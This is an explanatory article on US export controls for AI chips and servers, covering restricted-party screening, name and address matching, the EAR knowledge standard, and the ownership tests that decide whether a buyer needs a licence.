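# Screening buyers of export-controlled AI chips against restricted-party lists

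## What screening is meant to stop and the rules behind it

Restricted-party screening means comparing the names and addresses of everyone involved in a sale with government lists of people and companies that may not receive certain goods, or may receive them only under a licence. Exporters, banks and shipping companies of all kinds do it. Sellers of the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) do it because the United States wants to keep the most powerful of those chips, and the servers built around them, away from certain buyers, above all in China. Export officials use the term diversion when such an item reaches a user, a use or a country other than the declared or authorised one.

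Most of the rules are American. US firms design the leading AI chips, and the US claims legal authority over them wherever they go. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS also maintains the Entity List, which names foreign parties to whom sellers may not send specified kinds of items without a licence, which BIS often refuses. The International Trade Administration's *Consolidated Screening List* merges the Entity List with about a dozen others, from three departments, into one free, searchable file. The file is only an aid, because a match means the seller has to look further before shipping, and a search without a match leaves most of the legal questions open.

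### The chips, and why BIS controls them

BIS gives each kind of controlled good a classification number, and two of these numbers matter for AI. Entry 3A090 covers processors above set performance levels, measured mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. The entry has separate paragraphs for the fastest chips, a slower tier, and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor. Entry 4A090 covers computers and circuit assemblies that contain such processors, so building a chip into a server does not remove it from the controls.

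Some servers fall under other entries on the control list because of an extra feature such as encryption. To cover them, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) added a special paragraph to nine other entries, replacing an earlier catch-all phrase that covered anything on the list that was fast enough.

BIS gave military reasons for the present export controls. In the rule that began them, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the agency wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, to run autonomous systems for electronic warfare and radar, and to improve the calculations behind weapons design. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and "weaponized disinformation" to these concerns.

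Between those two rules, the policy moved "in fits and starts", according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. The October 2022 rule required a licence to send the controlled chips to anyone in China. In October 2023 BIS revised the technical definitions. It also added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, to the Entity List, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. From 17 November 2023, a licence was required wherever the buyer was located if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the EAR's name for the countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

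In January 2025, under the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended the licence requirement for the fastest chips to the whole world. In May 2025, under the Trump administration, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule had moved the 2023 headquarters requirement for the fastest chips into the same section of the regulations as the new worldwide requirement, so sellers began to ask whether the older requirement had lapsed too. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that the headquarters requirement still applied.

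Meanwhile, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had loosened one control in January 2026. It moved applications to sell Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and slower chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The latest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, formally repeals the Diffusion Rule, extends the licence requirement to five more countries and covers data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

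### Four questions, and the one that lists help with

Four facts about a sale decide whether the seller needs a licence: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, and what they will do with it. BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* puts them as questions in that order, and Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* gives the same four. (BIS adds a fifth, "What else do they do?", aimed at people whose financing, contracting or freight forwarding supports a weapons-proliferation project.)

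Suppose a data-centre operator in Portugal orders a rack of AI servers.

The seller starts by classifying the item, which it can do itself or ask BIS to do. A wrong classification does not excuse a missing licence. These servers come under 4A090. Office furniture, by contrast, has no entry of its own and falls into a residual class called EAR99. The country rules for listed technology would not apply to it, but the bans on particular recipients and uses still would.

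The next factor is the destination, meaning the country where the servers will end up, not the port where they first arrive. Shipping them to Portugal does not by itself trigger a licence requirement, but shipping them to China would.

The seller then checks the recipient. BIS tells sellers to consider the end user, the party taking the transfer, any intermediate consignee (a firm that takes delivery along the way) and anyone else in the transaction. The seller runs all these names through the Consolidated Screening List. For AI chips, it must also find out where the company at the top of the buyer's ownership chain has its headquarters, which a list of restricted parties isn't designed to show.

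Finally, the EAR restrict exports for certain uses, such as weapons programmes and, since November 2026, the large-scale renting of AI computing power to companies headquartered in China. A buyer who is on no restricted-party list may therefore still intend a prohibited use.

A problem under any one of the four headings is enough to require a licence. A search that returns no match therefore shows only that the names on the order were not on the lists that day. It does not show whether those names belong to the people who will end up with the servers, which is what matters for detecting diversion.

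### From the chip designer to the data centre

The seller in this example may never have spoken to the operator in Portugal. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how chips from Nvidia, the leading designer, reach their users. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, and some buy from a server builder such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE. Others buy through distributors and resellers, in which case a server can change hands several times.

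Nvidia sells the chips to a server builder and screens the builder. The builder puts the chips into a server, sells it to a distributor and screens the distributor. Only a few distributors are large, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, and they rarely deal with end customers. They sell to resellers and screen them. The reseller sells to the operator in Portugal and screens the operator, the freight company and anyone else on the paperwork. Firms higher up the chain may also check the operator's name against the lists, but they rely on the next firm down for that name.

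Avellar and Grunewald describe the resellers as a diffuse network of many smaller firms around the world. So the company best placed to notice that the operator has no building, or no customers, is often one of the smallest in the chain, and probably has the least money for compliance staff. After delivery, exporters generally cannot see whether a customer has passed its chips on to somebody else, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, an analysis from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

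Goods of US origin remain subject to the EAR abroad, even after the first sale. Some foreign-made goods are also subject to the EAR, if they contain more than a small share of controlled American content or are the direct product of American technology. The direct-product category is important here because factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips. The licence rules cover "reexports" from one foreign country to another and "transfers" within a single country. In March 2024 the Commerce, Treasury and Justice departments issued a joint note to foreign companies, which Avellar and Grunewald quote as saying that "the law follows the goods". According to Crowell & Moring's *Commerce, Treasury, DOJ Publish Tri-Seal Sanctions and Export Control Compliance Note* (2024), the departments stressed that foreign individuals and firms face legal exposure when they handle items subject to the EAR.

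If a reseller in Lisbon sends the server on to Shenzhen without a licence, the reseller has broken US law, even if it has no office in the United States. BIS can impose a civil penalty on its own authority. A criminal case is harder, since the Justice Department has to indict the people responsible and then secure their extradition. Detecting the violation may be harder still. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that anyone can practically track chips owned by a foreign company without formal cooperation between governments, because tracking them would require access to the company's records and perhaps inspections of its premises.

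Avellar and Grunewald explain that, under the present rules, Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a resale unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller intended to divert the chips.

### What counts as knowledge

The EAR define knowledge more broadly than ordinary speech does. The definition appears in BIS's *Definitions of Terms* and has been in force since 1996. As the blog NYU Compliance & Enforcement quotes it, knowledge includes both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will come about. Investigators may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or deliberate effort to avoid learning them. Under this definition, a distributor has knowledge if it thinks a reseller is very likely buying for a customer in China and deliberately avoids asking.

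BIS turns the definition into a procedure in its "Know Your Customer" guidance, part of *Steps for Using the EAR*. It starts with red flags, which are facts about a transaction that suggest an improper user, use or destination. If no red flag comes to the seller's attention, the seller may rely on what the customer has told it. It has no general duty to "go behind" the customer's statements unless another part of the regulations expressly creates one. If there is a red flag, the seller must inquire. The sale can go ahead if there is a good explanation. Otherwise, the seller should drop the sale or put the facts before BIS, for instance in a licence application. If the seller ships anyway, BIS may treat it as having known.

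A company also may not deliberately avoid learning about a sale ("self-blind"), for example by having its sales staff ask customers not to discuss where the product is going. BIS usually treats such a policy as an aggravating factor in a penalty case. The law can also attribute one employee's knowledge to the whole firm, so a salesperson's doubts about a buyer can make the company liable even if its compliance office never heard of them.

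The same standard applies to more than the sellers. A provision called General Prohibition Ten forbids anyone to proceed with a transaction, or to provide related shipping, financing or other services, while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. Morrison Foerster notes that recent enforcement has involved freight forwarders, banks and data-centre operators as well as exporters.

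Allocating blame this way is fair to an honest distributor whom a skilled liar has deceived, but it also means that chips can travel from California to Shenzhen with only the last seller or two having broken the law, so long as the cover story raised no red flag for the earlier sellers. The November 2026 rule narrows this gap somewhat by requiring chip exporters and data centres to investigate their customers' ownership as part of complying with its new data-centre control. A clean list search has never removed the duty to act on a red flag, so a seller who screens every name but ignores an absurd delivery address still risks liability.

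### Listed buyers, and unlisted buyers in a restricted country

Most Chinese companies are not on the Entity List but still need a licence for export-controlled AI chips. Newcomers often miss this because they assume the list names everyone who may not buy the chips. The licence requirement for these companies is country-wide. It applies to a particular kind of item and covers every buyer in the country, apart from stated exemptions. An Entity List entry restricts a particular party and can cover any item subject to the EAR, including office furniture. The table applies both rules to five imaginary buyers.

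| Buyer | Result of a list search | Licence for AI servers? | Licence for office furniture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed company in Shanghai | Match | Yes | If its entry requires one |
| Unlisted company in Shanghai | No match | Yes | Normally no |
| Unlisted Portuguese subsidiary of a Shanghai company | No match | Yes | Normally no |
| Listed company in Portugal | Match | If its entry requires one | If its entry requires one |
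| Unlisted company in Portugal with Portuguese owners | No match | No, unless the seller knows of a prohibited use or a planned diversion | Normally no |

The lists change little for a server openly bound for Shanghai, because the seller needs a licence whoever the buyer is. A listing can still affect the chance of getting that licence and the conditions attached to it. Under the January 2026 policy, BIS may approve H200-class chips for customers in China, but Morrison Foerster notes that the policy also restricts buyers from giving parties on the Entity List remote access to the chips.

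The lists matter more in countries like Portugal, where the destination alone doesn't trigger a licence requirement. There a match may be the only thing that stops a shipment, and anyone planning a diversion will try to make the sale fit the last row of the table. According to CSIS, Huawei, the Chinese technology company, and others did this before 2025 by having a third company buy the chips for them. That company was either Chinese and unlisted or based outside China, where most buyers needed no licence.

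The people arranging a diversion choose which names appear on the order, so the first question is how much diversion list screening can stop.

CSIS mentions a second route, which the lists can miss because the customer wants computing power and doesn't need to own the chips. Chinese companies could rent time in foreign data centres that had bought their chips legitimately, and train AI models there. When BIS (2026) announced the November rule, it acknowledged that cloud computing had made this kind of remote access increasingly possible. Every name in the sales chain can then be genuine, and the servers can stay in Portugal throughout their working lives. The Chinese customer's name appears only on a contract for computing time, which the firms that sold the hardware may never see.

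## Matching names against the lists

Before searching the lists, a reseller in Lisbon needs the name of every party to the Portuguese order, and the order form may give only one or two. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025) treats purchasers, intermediate consignees such as forwarding agents, ultimate consignees (the firms that finally take delivery) and end users as parties to a transaction. For this order, they might be a leasing company that pays for the servers, a freight forwarder in Rotterdam, a contractor that receives and installs the racks, and the data-centre operator. If any of the four is listed, the sale is subject to any licence requirement in that party's entry, so a listed forwarder can delay a sale to a respectable operator.

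The seller also searches the lists for the bank handling the payment, because Treasury sanctions may prohibit all dealings with it. According to BIS, the EAR do not forbid a wire transfer that involves an Entity List party, except under General Prohibition Ten.

Screening software can catch a listed party's name only if it is in a field the software checks. GlobalFoundries, an American chip manufacturer, automatically screened the "sold to" and "ship to" parties on its orders. According to BIS's *Proposed Charging Letter* (2024), a data-entry error put a listed Chinese firm's name in an address field instead, and the shipments went through.

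### What a match obliges the seller to do

The Consolidated Screening List combines lists that carry very different restrictions, so the first thing to check in any result is which list it came from. The table below shows how each list applies to a sale of AI servers.

| List | Department | Who is on it | Effect of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denied Persons List | Commerce | People and firms that have lost their export privileges | No dealing that would violate the denial order |
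| Entity List | Commerce | Foreign parties, and some addresses, that BIS considers a risk to US security or foreign policy | Licence needed, as far as the entry specifies |
| Military End-User List | Commerce | Foreign military end users | Licence needed for a set range of items |
| Unverified List | Commerce | Foreign parties that BIS could not verify | Red flag to resolve; signed statement if the sale needs no licence |
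| Nonproliferation Sanctions | State | Parties under sanctions tied to weapons proliferation | Depends on the statute |
| AECA Debarred List | State | Parties barred from the arms trade | The ban covers defence goods; for a civilian server, further inquiry |
| Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) List | Treasury | People and firms whose property the US has blocked | US persons generally may not deal with them |
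| Foreign Sanctions Evaders List | Treasury | Foreign parties that evaded US sanctions on Syria or Iran | No transactions by US persons or within the US |
| Sectoral Sanctions Identifications List | Treasury | Parties in certain sectors of the Russian economy | Limits on financing and debt |
| CAPTA List | Treasury | Foreign banks with restricted access to accounts at US banks | May affect the payment |
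| Non-SDN Menu-Based Sanctions List | Treasury | Parties under selected sanctions short of blocking | Depends on the sanctions chosen |
| Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List | Treasury | Companies under US investment restrictions | The restrictions concern securities; for a server, further inquiry |

The Entity List needs the closest reading because each entry has its own terms. An entry may require a licence for everything subject to the EAR or only for some controlled items. BIS rules out nearly all licence exceptions, the standing permissions that would otherwise let a seller ship without applying. It most often reviews applications under a presumption of denial.

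BIS puts a foreign party on the Unverified List when the agency cannot complete an end-use check, a visit or inquiry to confirm that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be and are used for the declared purpose. Under the eCFR's *Restrictions on exports, reexports and transfers (in-country)*, this may happen because the company cannot show what became of the goods, officials cannot find the company, or its government refuses to cooperate. A firm can therefore be listed through no fault of its own.

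If a sale to an unverified party needs no licence, the seller must first get a signed statement from that party. The statement must give a physical address, not a post office box, and declare the end use, end user and destination country. In it, the party also promises not to pass the goods on illegally and agrees to checks on items from the last five years. A smuggler could easily sign such a statement, though the signature might help investigators later.

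For an American seller, a match with the SDN List usually ends the sale. A foreign reseller may be outside Treasury's rules but still need a Commerce licence. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* requires one when the SDN entry carries any of 14 identifiers, which cover Russia and Belarus, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, and drug trafficking and other organised crime. The International Trade Administration mentions only six identifiers in its summary of the list, none of them for Russia or Belarus. This discrepancy is a good reason to follow the agency's advice to check the official publications before acting on a match.

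Some matches also mean that BIS will refuse a licence application. Under eCFR's *Licensing policy regarding persons sanctioned pursuant to specified statutes*, it does so if any party to the sale, including an intermediate consignee, is under certain sanctions.

### Near matches, aliases and Chinese names

A search for identical text misses a name when the two versions differ by even a hyphen. Fuzzy matching looks for similar text instead. The International Trade Administration describes its version as counting the changes needed to turn one word into another. For example, "star" is one change away from "stir" (a substitution), "stars" (an insertion) and "tar" (a deletion). The search returns exact and near matches, each with a score.

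The search page run by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers sanctions, measures similarity differently. OFAC's *What is the difference between the previous version of Sanctions List Search* names two of the methods the page uses. Jaro-Winkler compares the letters that two names share and their order, with extra weight on the opening letters. Soundex reduces each name to a short code for how it sounds in English.

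Chinese names are hard to match with any of these methods, because there are several ways to write the same characters in the Latin alphabet. Suppose a listed company is called 北湖 ("north lake"). In the standard modern spelling of Mandarin it is Beihu. An older system gives Peihu, which is one letter away, and a fuzzy search should find it. A Hong Kong office might use the Cantonese pronunciation, Pak Wu, which changes four of the five letters. The company could also trade under the English translation, North Lake, which no comparison of spelling will connect with Beihu.

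Conversely, different Chinese names can look identical in Latin letters. The surnames 张 and 章 both become Zhang. An exact match on a common name such as Zhang Wei is therefore very weak evidence that two people are the same until the reviewer also has an address, a date of birth or an identity number to compare.

Aliases fill part of the gap. Entity List entries can include other names that a party uses, and BIS applies the main entry's licence requirement to all of them. OpenSanctions' *Tuning the matching algorithm* describes a matcher, modelled on OFAC's tool, that compares the search term with every recorded name and alias and keeps the best score. If the entry for Beihu gives North Lake as an alias, a search for "North Lake" matches it easily. An alias can also be an abbreviation. In a case against the American manufacturer Solventum, the purchase order carried "SMSC", a listed alias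 of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC South, according to Global Sanctions' *US reaches settlement agreement with Solventum over unlawful liqui-cel exports* (2026).

But an alias helps only after BIS has learned of it and typed it correctly. In September 2025, BIS corrected typographical errors in 27 Entity List entries, 11 of them Chinese (BIS, 2025).

Screeners also have to decide how similar two names must be before a person reviews the match. A lower threshold catches more disguised names but produces more false alarms. OFAC (2014) declines to recommend a figure and tells users to rely on their own assessment of risk. Thomson Reuters, which sells screening software, reports that most of its customers set the threshold at 80 percent. That figure does not transfer to other products, because another algorithm may score the same pair of names quite differently.

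### Matching addresses

A buyer can register a new company name in a few days but may keep the same office. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions Address Screening* (2024) "strongly recommends" searching for addresses as well as names. If a customer shares an address with a listed company, that is a red flag, and the seller must establish that the two are separate and that the customer doesn't intend to pass the goods to the listed company.

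Since June 2024, some Entity List entries have listed only an address, with no name. BIS began with eight addresses in Hong Kong, which belonged to service providers, such as temporary offices, that shell companies used repeatedly to buy or ship controlled goods (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). A sale can need a licence if the purchaser, consignee or end user is at one of these addresses, whatever its name.

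Two addresses can match even if they are formatted or spelled differently. In one of its invented examples, BIS treats "Suite 3, 4/F, 123 Main Street" and "Room 03, 4th Floor, 123 Main Street" as the same place. It also treats "FaYuen Street" and "Fa-Yuan Street" as the same street. A seller who cannot confidently rule out a match must assume there is one.

To look up an address in the Consolidated Screening List, the user leaves the name blank, turns off fuzzy matching and types the address. OFAC's search page applies fuzzy logic only to the name field, according to OFAC's *How does Sanctions List Search work?* (2021). A seller may therefore have to try several spellings of a street by hand to meet BIS's standard.

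Sellers do not always have an address to screen. At an advisory committee meeting in June 2024, an industry official complained that their company did not always collect one at the point of sale, Export Compliance Daily reported. Other sellers have the address but lack software to screen it. Teledyne FLIR, an American maker of thermal cameras, asked its screening vendor about the address-only entries soon after BIS introduced them but still shipped to one of the addresses eight times that year, according to BIS's *Order Relating to Teledyne FLIR LLC*.

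### Clearing a match and searching again

A match is only a candidate until somebody has compared the two parties. Say the search for the Portuguese operator returns a listed Hong Kong company with a similar name. BIS suggests comparing addresses, corporate officers, business activities and contact details, which the reviewer may be able to find on the companies' websites. If the operator has different directors, a different line of business and no visible connection with Hong Kong, the reviewer can clear the alert. If the operator is the listed company, the terms of the listing apply even though the company has moved since BIS wrote the entry.

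The reviewer then records how they reached the decision. When a seller goes ahead with a customer that BIS has warned it about, BIS (2024) advises the seller to record the information it received, the steps it took to verify that information, and the reasoning behind its conclusion. It makes sense to keep the same record for ordinary matches, because without one a seller would struggle to show that it had resolved a doubt rather than ignored it, and the next employee to see the same alert would have to start again.

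A buyer that clears screening can be added to a list the following week. BIS's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025), the same September rule that corrected the typing errors, added 32 parties. The consolidated file updates automatically at 5 a.m. Washington time each day, provided the agencies have supplied their new data. According to *Trade.gov Consolidated Screening List*, an article from the data firm AI Analytics, companies usually screen new customers at the outset, when they place an order and before shipment, and periodically rescreen their whole customer base. The check before shipment matters most for servers with a long wait between order and delivery.

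### How much better matching can achieve

In an invented example, a distributor has 10,000 counterparties, and 20 of them are diverters. Two of the diverters are on a restricted-party list, and no other counterparty is. The distributor's software flags 95 percent of listed parties and wrongly flags 3 percent of unlisted ones.

On average, the software flags 1.9 of the two listed diverters (2 × 0.95) and about 300 of the unlisted counterparties (9,998 × 0.03). About one in 160 of these roughly 302 alerts is genuine. Reviewing them all at 15 minutes each takes about 75 hours.

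The other 18 diverters are not on any list. The software will occasionally flag one because its name happens to resemble a listed name. A reviewer who only compares identities will then clear it, correctly concluding that it is a different company.

The same reasoning gives a general formula. Start with the number of diverters and multiply by the share of them that are listed. Multiply the result by the share of those matches that the search finds, and then by the share of correct hits on which the seller acts by stopping the sale. Dividing by the original number of diverters leaves:

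**share stopped = share of diverters listed × share of matches found × share of hits acted on**

If the seller acts on every correct hit, the share stopped with the numbers above is 0.10 × 0.95 × 1 = 9.5 percent, or 1.9 of the 20. The next table shows the results for different inputs.

| Scenario | Diverters listed | Matches found | Hits acted on | Diverters stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 95% | 100% | 9.5% |
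| Perfect matching | 10% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Staff wrongly clear one true hit in five | 10% | 95% | 80% | 7.6% |
| Twice as many diverters listed | 20% | 95% | 100% | 19% |
| Half of diverters listed, weaker matching | 50% | 80% | 100% | 40% |

Perfect matching software would raise the share of diverters stopped by half a percentage point. That share can never exceed the share listed, because the other two factors cannot exceed 100 percent. At the starting point, listing one more percentage point of diverters raises the share stopped by 0.95 of a point, while one more point of matching accuracy raises it by only 0.1.

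Pursuing that accuracy can produce many more false alerts. Suppose the distributor lowers its threshold until the software finds 99 percent of true matches, and the false match rate rises from 3 to 10 percent. The software now finds 1.98 listed diverters instead of 1.9, and the reviewers get about 1,000 false alerts instead of 300. That is nearly 9,000 extra false alerts for each additional diverter found. A seller might still accept the extra reviews for such a small improvement, given what a single rack of AI servers is worth and how large the penalties can be.

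The formula counts customers, not chips, so a large diverter has the same weight as a small one. It also ignores deterrence, although a listing may persuade a company to give up or force it to pay a middleman. Most importantly, the share of diverters listed can change, because listed companies can order through unlisted ones, as Huawei did. For screening purposes, a diverter counts as listed only if a listed name, alias or address appears in the information the seller has collected on the parties.

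### Names outside the consolidated file

A seller who wants to raise the share of diverters listed needs more names, and some of them exist outside the Consolidated Screening List. BIS itself sends private warnings to companies and universities. BIS (2024) sets out four kinds:

- A "supplier list" letter names foreign parties that may be diverting goods. The recipient must look for red flags before selling to them.
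- A Project Guardian request asks the recipient to watch for a particular party or for inquiries about a particular item, to refuse or suspend any such order, and to contact BIS.
- A "red flag" letter warns that an existing customer may have illegally passed on the same type of item before. The recipient must resolve the concern before it fills another order.
- An "is informed" letter imposes a licence requirement on the recipient for specified items, parties, destinations or activities. Shipping without the licence is a violation like any other.

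The supplier-list letters that BIS began sending in March 2024 covered about 700 foreign firms suspected of supplying Russia, and BIS had not published the lists by that July, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Suggests Exporters Use New Screening Database to Minimize Russia Risks* (2024). Private letters let BIS act on information that it may not be ready to publish. But two distributors can screen the same name with the same software and have different duties, because only one of them received the letter. A middleman turned away by the distributor that received it can try the other.

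The Military End-User List is also incomplete by design. BIS's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* makes exporters responsible for finding out whether an unlisted company in China is a military end user, which includes any firm whose activities are meant to support military uses. Outside China and the other countries the rule covers, it applies only to listed military end users. The Lisbon reseller therefore has no duty under this rule to look for unlisted Chinese military firms in Portugal, although the headquarters requirement for AI chips may still apply to those firms.

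In July 2024, BIS also recommended a non-government source, the Trade Integrity Project, an initiative of the UK-based Open-Source Centre. The project uses public trade data to identify companies in third countries that have shipped certain goods to Russia since 2023. These goods fall into 50 categories that the United States, the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom have identified as priorities for Russia's weapons programmes. BIS urges sellers of those goods to search the project's website as well as the consolidated file, and to look closely at any company that appears there. Appearing there does not in itself create a licence requirement. The data is of limited help for AI chips because it records shipments to Russia and would not reveal a middleman who supplies only China. Still, a reseller's history of supplying Russia is a reason against selling it AI servers.

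Other governments keep their own lists, which the US file does not include. European Union sanctions forbid a company in Lisbon to make funds or goods available to parties whose assets the EU has frozen. A separate annex to the EU's Russia sanctions names companies, including some in China and Hong Kong, that face tighter limits on goods with military uses. The United Kingdom also publishes a sanctions list.

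Japan's Foreign End User List names organisations that may be involved in developing weapons of mass destruction. Exporters in Japan need a licence to supply them unless the goods clearly will not be used for that purpose. Taiwan's list is the most directly relevant to AI hardware because so much of it is made in Taiwan. In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, so companies in Taiwan need a Taiwanese permit to send them controlled goods, whatever American law requires.

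## Tracing who owns the buyer

A subsidiary is a separate company with its own name, address and directors. If a listed firm in Shanghai sets up a company in Portugal under a new name, a search for that name returns nothing until BIS lists the new company too. To find the connection, the seller has to know who owns the buyer and search for the owners as well.

Suppose the Lisbon reseller asks the Portuguese data-centre operator, X, for its share register. H, a holding company in Singapore, owns 40 percent of X. B, a firm in Beijing, owns 15 percent, and many small Portuguese investors own the other 45 percent. A, a firm in Shanghai, owns 60 percent of H. A and B are on the Entity List, but H and X are not.

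**A → 60% → H → 40% → X ← 15% ← B**

Three ownership tests could determine whether the reseller needs a licence to sell AI servers to X. They give different results, and one is currently suspended.

### The "legally distinct" standard

Under BIS's older standard, which is in force again during the suspension, a listing does not cover related companies that are legally distinct from the listed one. It therefore covers a firm's branches in the same country, even if they trade under another name, but not its subsidiaries, unless BIS lists them separately.

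For most entries, the standard also limits a listing to the country where the firm is listed. BIS gives an example in the Federal Register's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025). If a listed Chinese firm had a sales office in Malaysia, the listing did not cover that office unless BIS had also listed it or there was information that the goods were meant for the firm in China. Only three entries on the Entity List applied worldwide.

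H and X are both separate companies, so under this standard A's or B's listing does not require the reseller to get a licence. The reseller still cannot sell to X if it has reason to know that X is a front for A. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* notes that General Prohibition Ten covers agents, fronts and shell companies regardless of who owns them.

Matt Axelrod, a former head of export enforcement at BIS, told the screening-data company Kharon that it was "easy" for a listed company to set up a subsidiary that the Entity List didn't cover. BIS responded by adding affiliates to the list one at a time. Each addition took a new rule, and the listed company could then register another subsidiary.

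### The 50 percent rule

On 29 September 2025, BIS replaced this standard with the Affiliates Rule, which took effect the same day. Under the rule, a foreign company faces the same restrictions as its listed owners if they hold at least 50 percent of it, directly or indirectly, alone or together. The rule applies in every foreign country and also extends listings to foreign branches, such as the Malaysian sales office.

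BIS modelled the rule on one the Treasury has long applied to the SDN List. Owners count if they are on the Entity List, the Military End-User List or the parts of the SDN List for which BIS requires a licence. Davis Polk's *BIS adopts 50% rule* (2025) points out that stakes add up across these lists, so the rule covers a company that is 30 percent owned by a firm on the Entity List and 20 percent owned by one on the Military End-User List. If the owners' entries carry different terms, the strictest apply.

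The rule does not cover American companies, or companies owned by parties on the Unverified List or the Denied Persons List. It also does not restrict a parent company merely because its subsidiary is listed, although BIS advises caution.

Whether X is caught depends on how much of H's stake counts. One could multiply the stakes along the chain. A owns 60 percent of H, and H owns 40 percent of X, so A indirectly owns 24 percent of X. Adding B's 15 percent brings the total to 39 percent, and X is not caught.

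BIS counts differently. Under the rule's text, the 50 percent can include stakes held by listed companies and by unlisted companies that are restricted because of who owns them. A's 60 percent stake in H makes H restricted, so all of H's 40 percent stake in X counts. Adding B's 15 percent brings the total to 55 percent, so X is restricted.

An example in the Federal Register text confirms this reading. Two listed companies own 35 and 15 percent of a third company, which owns half of a fourth. Multiplying the stakes gives the listed companies only 25 percent of the fourth company, but BIS treats it as restricted. Davis Polk calls this the "light switch" principle, because each company in the chain is either fully restricted or disregarded.

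The next table changes only A's stake in H.

| A's stake in H | Is H restricted? | Share of X that counts | Share of X by multiplication | Is X restricted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Yes | 40 + 15 = 55% | 40 + 15 = 55% | Yes |
| 60% | Yes | 40 + 15 = 55% | 24 + 15 = 39% | Yes |
| 50% | Yes | 40 + 15 = 55% | 20 + 15 = 35% | Yes |
| 49% | No | 0 + 15 = 15% | 19.6 + 15 = 34.6% | No |

If A's stake in H drops from 50 to 49 percent, the share of X that counts falls by 40 points. The method can also miss companies that a listed firm mostly owns. In an example from Davis Polk, a sanctioned company owns 49 percent of a middle company and 40 percent of a target, and the middle company owns the target's other 60 percent. The sanctioned company's economic share of the target is about 69 percent, but the Treasury does not treat the target as blocked. BIS's published answers do not cover this case,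 and Davis Polk expects BIS to follow the Treasury.

Under the rule, a seller that knows a customer has a listed owner must itself find out how large the stake is. If it cannot, it must obtain a licence, unless a licence exception is available. Liability is strict, so a seller that ships to a restricted subsidiary without a licence has broken the rule even if it did not know who the owner was, and its knowledge affects only the size of the penalty.

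### Suspended after six weeks

The Affiliates Rule was in force for only six weeks. From the start, a temporary general licence permitted sales to restricted affiliates in NATO members and other allied countries. The licence would have allowed sales to X under this rule.

The United States announced a one-year pause of the Affiliates Rule on 30 October 2025, after trade negotiations with China, and BIS put the pause into effect on 10 November. *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (Egan, Fisch and colleagues) reports that China agreed in return to suspend its new export controls on rare earths and related measures for the same period. BIS suspended the whole rule, including for affiliates of listed companies with no connection to China.

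Under the suspension notice in the Federal Register (2025), the rule was due to return automatically on 10 November 2026. The day before, BIS published a second stay, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which keeps the rule out of force until 10 January 2027. China extended the suspension of several of its own trade measures by two months at the same time, according to Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

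BIS had made no further change by early December 2026. Unless it acts again, the rule will return in January, so a reseller who takes an order now for delivery in February has to plan for both outcomes. When the rule first took effect, BIS exempted only shipments already on their way, and only if they arrived within a month. The temporary licence for allied countries expired in 2025, so the reseller cannot count on that either.

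### The ultimate parent test

The suspension did not affect the 2023 headquarters requirement for AI chips, which depends on where the buyer or its ultimate parent is based. The requirement therefore applies to Apex, the Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, whether or not BIS lists it.

In a few cases, an exception replaces the licence. Under one described in BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023), the seller of certain chips could notify the agency and ship unless it demanded a licence application within 25 days. The notification had to name the end user, and a distributor could not be a party to it.

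The test is easy to apply to H. A owns most of H and has its headquarters in Shanghai. If nobody outside China owns A, a seller therefore needs a licence to send an AI server to H in Singapore or anywhere else outside the United States.

X is harder because no single shareholder has a majority. H is the largest shareholder, which might make A the ultimate parent, but A's chain holds only 40 percent of the shares, and the small Portuguese investors together hold more. A and B, both Chinese, account for 55 percent if H's whole stake counts. However, the published wording of the requirement does not provide for adding up stakes by nationality, whereas the Affiliates Rule does add up the stakes of listed owners. BIS's 2023 answers use the term "ultimate parent" without defining it, and Baker McKenzie (2026) asks whether a company can have more than one. A cautious reseller would ask BIS for an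 advisory opinion, or apply for a licence, before selling to X.

| Test | Position in early December 2026 | Licence to sell AI servers to H? | Licence to sell AI servers to X? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legally distinct standard | In force | No | No |
| Affiliates Rule | Suspended until 10 January 2027 | Yes, if A's entry covers them | Yes, if A's or B's entry covers them |
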